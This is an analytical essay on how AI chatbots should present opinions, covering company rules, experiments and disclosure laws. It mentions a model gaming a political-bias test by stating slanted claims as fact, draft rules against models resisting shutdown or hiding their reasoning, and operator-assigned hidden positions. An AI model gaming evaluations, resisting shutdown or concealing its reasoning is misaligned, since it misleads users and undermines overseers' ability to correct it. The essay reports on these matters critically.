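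According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version's standard of honesty and transparency includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Researchers disagree about whether models have beliefs, so a chatbot that flatly says "I don't have opinions" seems to express more certainty than anyone has. Saying "I don't take sides on this" describes only the model's conduct, which users can check.

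OpenAI also deliberately leaves many details of the persona's style and personality for users' preferences to fill in. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese comparison of the new *Model Spec* with the August version, reports that OpenAI removed most of its detailed rules on style. One user's chatbot might therefore say "I reckon" while another's avoids the first person, even though the model would tell both users the same thing about rents. OpenAI also states that its models don't yet fully reflect the *Spec*, so the rules are evidence of what the company wants rather than of what a chatbot will say.

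#### Counting opinions as bias

In 2025 OpenAI published a test of political bias in its models. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* quotes the company's reasoning that people use ChatGPT to explore ideas, which "only works if they trust ChatGPT to be objective". The test penalizes a model for acting as if it has personal political opinions, for amplifying a user's emotional political language and for covering contested topics one-sidedly. The article objects that OpenAI never defines "bias".

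Under the first of these criteria, "I think rent control mostly backfires" counts against the model even if the evidence supports it. A model could improve its score by dropping "I think" and stating the claim as fact. The user would then get the same slant with less warning that it is an opinion. The criterion on one-sided coverage should catch some of these cases, but only if graders notice what the answer leaves out, which is harder than spotting a first-person phrase.

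OpenAI's reasoning also conflates being objective with seeming objective. If people trust ChatGPT to be objective and it isn't, their trust makes its bias more harmful. A test that rewarded accurate trust would check whether users can tell when the model's answers are biased, as well as whether the model avoids sounding opinionated.

Many people seem to approve of OpenAI's principles. In a study of public input, OpenAI compared people's rankings of chatbot responses with those of a model that applied the *Model Spec*. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time, and agreement was high on principles about objectivity and expressing uncertainty. But political content was one of the areas where disagreements clustered. People may like objectivity in general but disagree about what counts as an objective answer on a political issue.

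### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models applies its honesty rules to sincere assertions but not performative ones, so Claude isn't lying when it writes a persuasive essay against rent control at a user's request.

Whether a chatbot's claim is sincere or performative depends on what both sides know. A user who asks for an essay knows that its claims are performative, but a user of a housing adviser doesn't know this if the operator has secretly assigned the adviser a position. Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid creating false impressions through misleading framing or selective emphasis, so removing "I think" from a slanted summary wouldn't be enough.

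Under the constitution, Claude should be as reticent on contested political issues as a professional who deals with the public. It should give balanced information and generally keep its personal opinions to itself. This is closer to declining to share a view than to denying that there is one. Rent control is partly an empirical question, so Claude would report the evidence on supply and rents, then decline to say whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

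Reticence may work differently for a chatbot than for a doctor. Patients assume that a doctor who won't discuss her politics still has political views, and they can allow for that. Users don't know whether a reticent chatbot has a view it isn't sharing or no view at all, so they may read the reticence as neutrality.

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution. It would be odd for a company to train a persona to care about honesty and fairness and then have it claim to have no values or opinions. A persona that follows rules can disclaim opinions more naturally, though the rules still reflect somebody's values.

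### Suleyman's case against seeming conscious

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wants developers to avoid personas that seem to have a mind. He set out his argument in a 2025 essay, *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers could soon build a system with all the outward signs of consciousness, such as a lasting memory, a consistent personality and claims about its own experiences.
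2. Nobody can observe consciousness directly, so people judge it by these signs. Many would conclude that the system is conscious, whether or not it is.
3. Some of them would become unhealthily attached to it, and others would campaign for its rights, at the expense of people and animals who can suffer.
4. Developers should therefore leave the signs out, and build AI that doesn't claim to have feelings, desires or experiences.

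Microsoft has since drafted rules for its own models. Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that Suleyman called the code a constitution of sorts for future models. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) describes two of its prohibitions, which bar models from resisting shutdown and from hiding their reasoning.

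The second step of Suleyman's argument has some support, because a chatbot can seem more conscious when it reflects on its own thinking or expresses emotion. But his argument is mainly about feelings, and a persona can state a view without claiming any. For example, it can say "The studies point to fewer homes, so I'd expect a cap to backfire" without adding "It breaks my heart to see renters suffer." In the experiment by Colombatto and colleagues, people who thought ChatGPT was more conscious didn't follow its advice more often. Removing the signs of consciousness might therefore prevent the attachments that worry Suleyman but have little effect on how people use a chatbot's answers on rent control.

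Critics can reply that a trained denial may be dishonest too. If a company trains a model to say "I have no experiences and no views", the model will say so whether or not it is true, so the user learns nothing about the model from the denial. She may still assume the model knows, since people usually know whether they have opinions. Anthropic takes this side in its constitution. It could train Claude to deny confidently that it is the kind of being whose welfare matters, but it doesn't think the evidence justifies that confidence.

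Suleyman could answer that a trained claim to have experiences would be just as uninformative as a trained denial, so companies might as well choose the wording that does less harm. That seems right if the choice is only between a confident claim and a confident denial. But a company can also train a chatbot to say that nobody has settled the question and that its own word isn't evidence either way. This answer is true, though it may intrigue some users who take "nobody knows" as a hint of an inner life.

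A chatbot rarely needs to say whether it has views about housing. A user who asks about rent control usually wants to know about rents. If the chatbot answers with evidence and doesn't comment on its own mind, it avoids making a dubious claim to have views or a dubious denial. The difficulty returns only if the user asks, "Yes, but what do you think?"

### Trust in chatbots that take sides

*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to different ways of handling opinions. Eighty-three participants prepared for an online discussion of a social issue by talking to a chatbot. The chatbot gave some participants arguments on both sides, always opposed what others said, and always supported what the rest said. Each participant then discussed the same issue with another person.

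Talking to the opposing chatbot tended to lower people's trust in it, but these people also changed their opinions most. Trust therefore did not match influence, which was also true in several of the advice experiments. People who had talked to the reinforcing chatbot used more agreeable language with their human partner afterwards.

The experiment had only 83 participants. If they were split evenly, each group had about 28, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation between two groups. Smaller differences could easily have gone unnoticed.

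The reinforcing and opposing chatbots both based their positions on the user's, so neither had a view of its own in any ordinary sense. The opposing one, for example, would have defended rent control to a critic and attacked it to a supporter. A persona with a settled view would agree with some users and disagree with others. It might lose some trust among those who disagreed, but if it gave reasons and admitted uncertainty, it would probably annoy people less than a chatbot that contradicts everything they say.

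A company that wants users to trust its chatbot therefore has a commercial reason not to contradict them. A balanced persona avoids contradicting them, but so does one that agrees with everybody. The same experiment suggests that a chatbot that opposes people may do more to get them to reconsider their opinions before a discussion, even if they trust it less. A user can get this benefit from a persona without views by asking the chatbot to argue against her, and she then knows that it is playing a role.

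### A standard for acceptable influence

Whichever policy a developer chooses, its chatbot will influence some people's opinions. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a way to judge whether that influence is acceptable without first settling who is right about the issue. It compares the chatbot's influence with that of *deliberative polls*, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them vetted and balanced materials, have them discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. Hewitt and colleagues think this process is hard to call manipulative, because people change their minds mainly for reasons they recognize and accept.

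In one study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters discussed policies that earlier deliberative polls had covered, and the rest, a control group, talked about travel. The models had no instructions to persuade anyone. Across 65 proposals, average opinion after the policy conversations tended to shift in the same direction as it had in the polls. The control group showed no such pattern, and the six models had similar effects.

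Deliberative polls narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by an average of 0.31 points on 0-to-10 scales, while conversations with models left it about the same. The overall spread of opinion shrank in the polls and grew slightly after the conversations, although the growth wasn't significantly larger than in the control group. One likely reason is that people in a deliberative poll have to listen to opponents, while a chatbot conversation has only one user.

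Researchers could use this method to compare the five policies on rent control. Suppose a deliberative poll reduced average support for a cap from 60% to 52%. They could then give each group of users a persona that follows a different policy, such as denying that it has views or stating one. If support in one group dropped to 53%, that persona's effect would resemble the poll's. A much larger drop, to 35%, would suggest that something besides the balanced evidence had influenced users.

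But a persona could match the poll for bad reasons. The averages would look the same whether people moved from 60% to 53% because they had considered the studies or because they assumed that a machine must be neutral. Hewitt and colleagues accept that models may change beliefs in quite different ways from deliberation, and they don't want developers to train models to match the polls. The standard can detect suspicious influence, but to learn whether users understood whose view they were hearing, researchers would also have to ask them.

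### Laws that require a chatbot to identify itself

Governments have mostly regulated a simpler matter, which is whether people know they are talking to an AI. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026, requires providers to design AI systems so that people who deal with them directly learn they are interacting with an AI. The duty doesn't apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person in the circumstances. The exception probably covers someone who opens ChatGPT to ask about rent control.

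California's SB 243 took effect on January 1, 2026 and covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs. If a reasonable person could mistake such a chatbot for a human, its operator must clearly disclose that it is an AI. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind the user at least every three hours that it isn't human and to take a break.

In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China proposed rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally. Under the draft, providers would have to tell users prominently that they were dealing with an AI, and remind them again if they showed signs of depending on it too much. Providers would also have to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, through a pop-up or similar notice.

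Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study how people use technology for health and support, argued in 2026 that repeatedly reminding users that a chatbot isn't a person may harm some of the people the reminders are supposed to protect. Users of companion chatbots generally know they aren't talking to a person, and some confide in a chatbot for that reason, since it won't judge them or gossip. If someone is isolated and distressed, a message that her confidant isn't real could worsen her loneliness just when she is looking for help.

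The size of this risk is uncertain. In the experiment by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, warnings above a conversation didn't change people's sense that the chatbot understood and cared about them, so a banner may have little effect, good or bad. But each participant had only one conversation, and the concern is about people with long attachments to a chatbot. A trial would need to include such people, compare reminders on a fixed schedule with ones that respond to the conversation, and measure distress as well as time spent with the chatbot.

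These duties correct the belief that a human is typing, which few users of a well-known chatbot hold, but they don't deal directly with belief attribution. A user can know she is talking to a machine and still think the machine opposes rent control. Telling her again that it is a machine gives her no new reason to doubt that "I think" reports a belief. Labels still matter where people would otherwise be unsure whether they are talking to a machine, and they can change how people interpret a remark, as in Rao and colleagues' irony experiment.

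Rules against manipulation come closer to addressing this problem. The Chinese draft would ban services from using misleading information or emotional traps to push users into unreasonable decisions, and Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits certain harmful forms of manipulation. A housing adviser that calmly argues one side would probably break neither rule, even though its users may mistake its assigned position for an independent judgment.

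A disclosure meant to keep users from mistaking a chatbot's stated opinion for a sincere belief would explain where the opinion came from. If a landlords' association has told its chatbot to oppose rent control, a notice could read: "The association that runs this service has instructed it to argue against rent control." Users would then know that the stated view is performative and whose interests it serves. They would also know which way the chatbot is slanted, which they could not learn from a notice that says only "You are talking to an AI."
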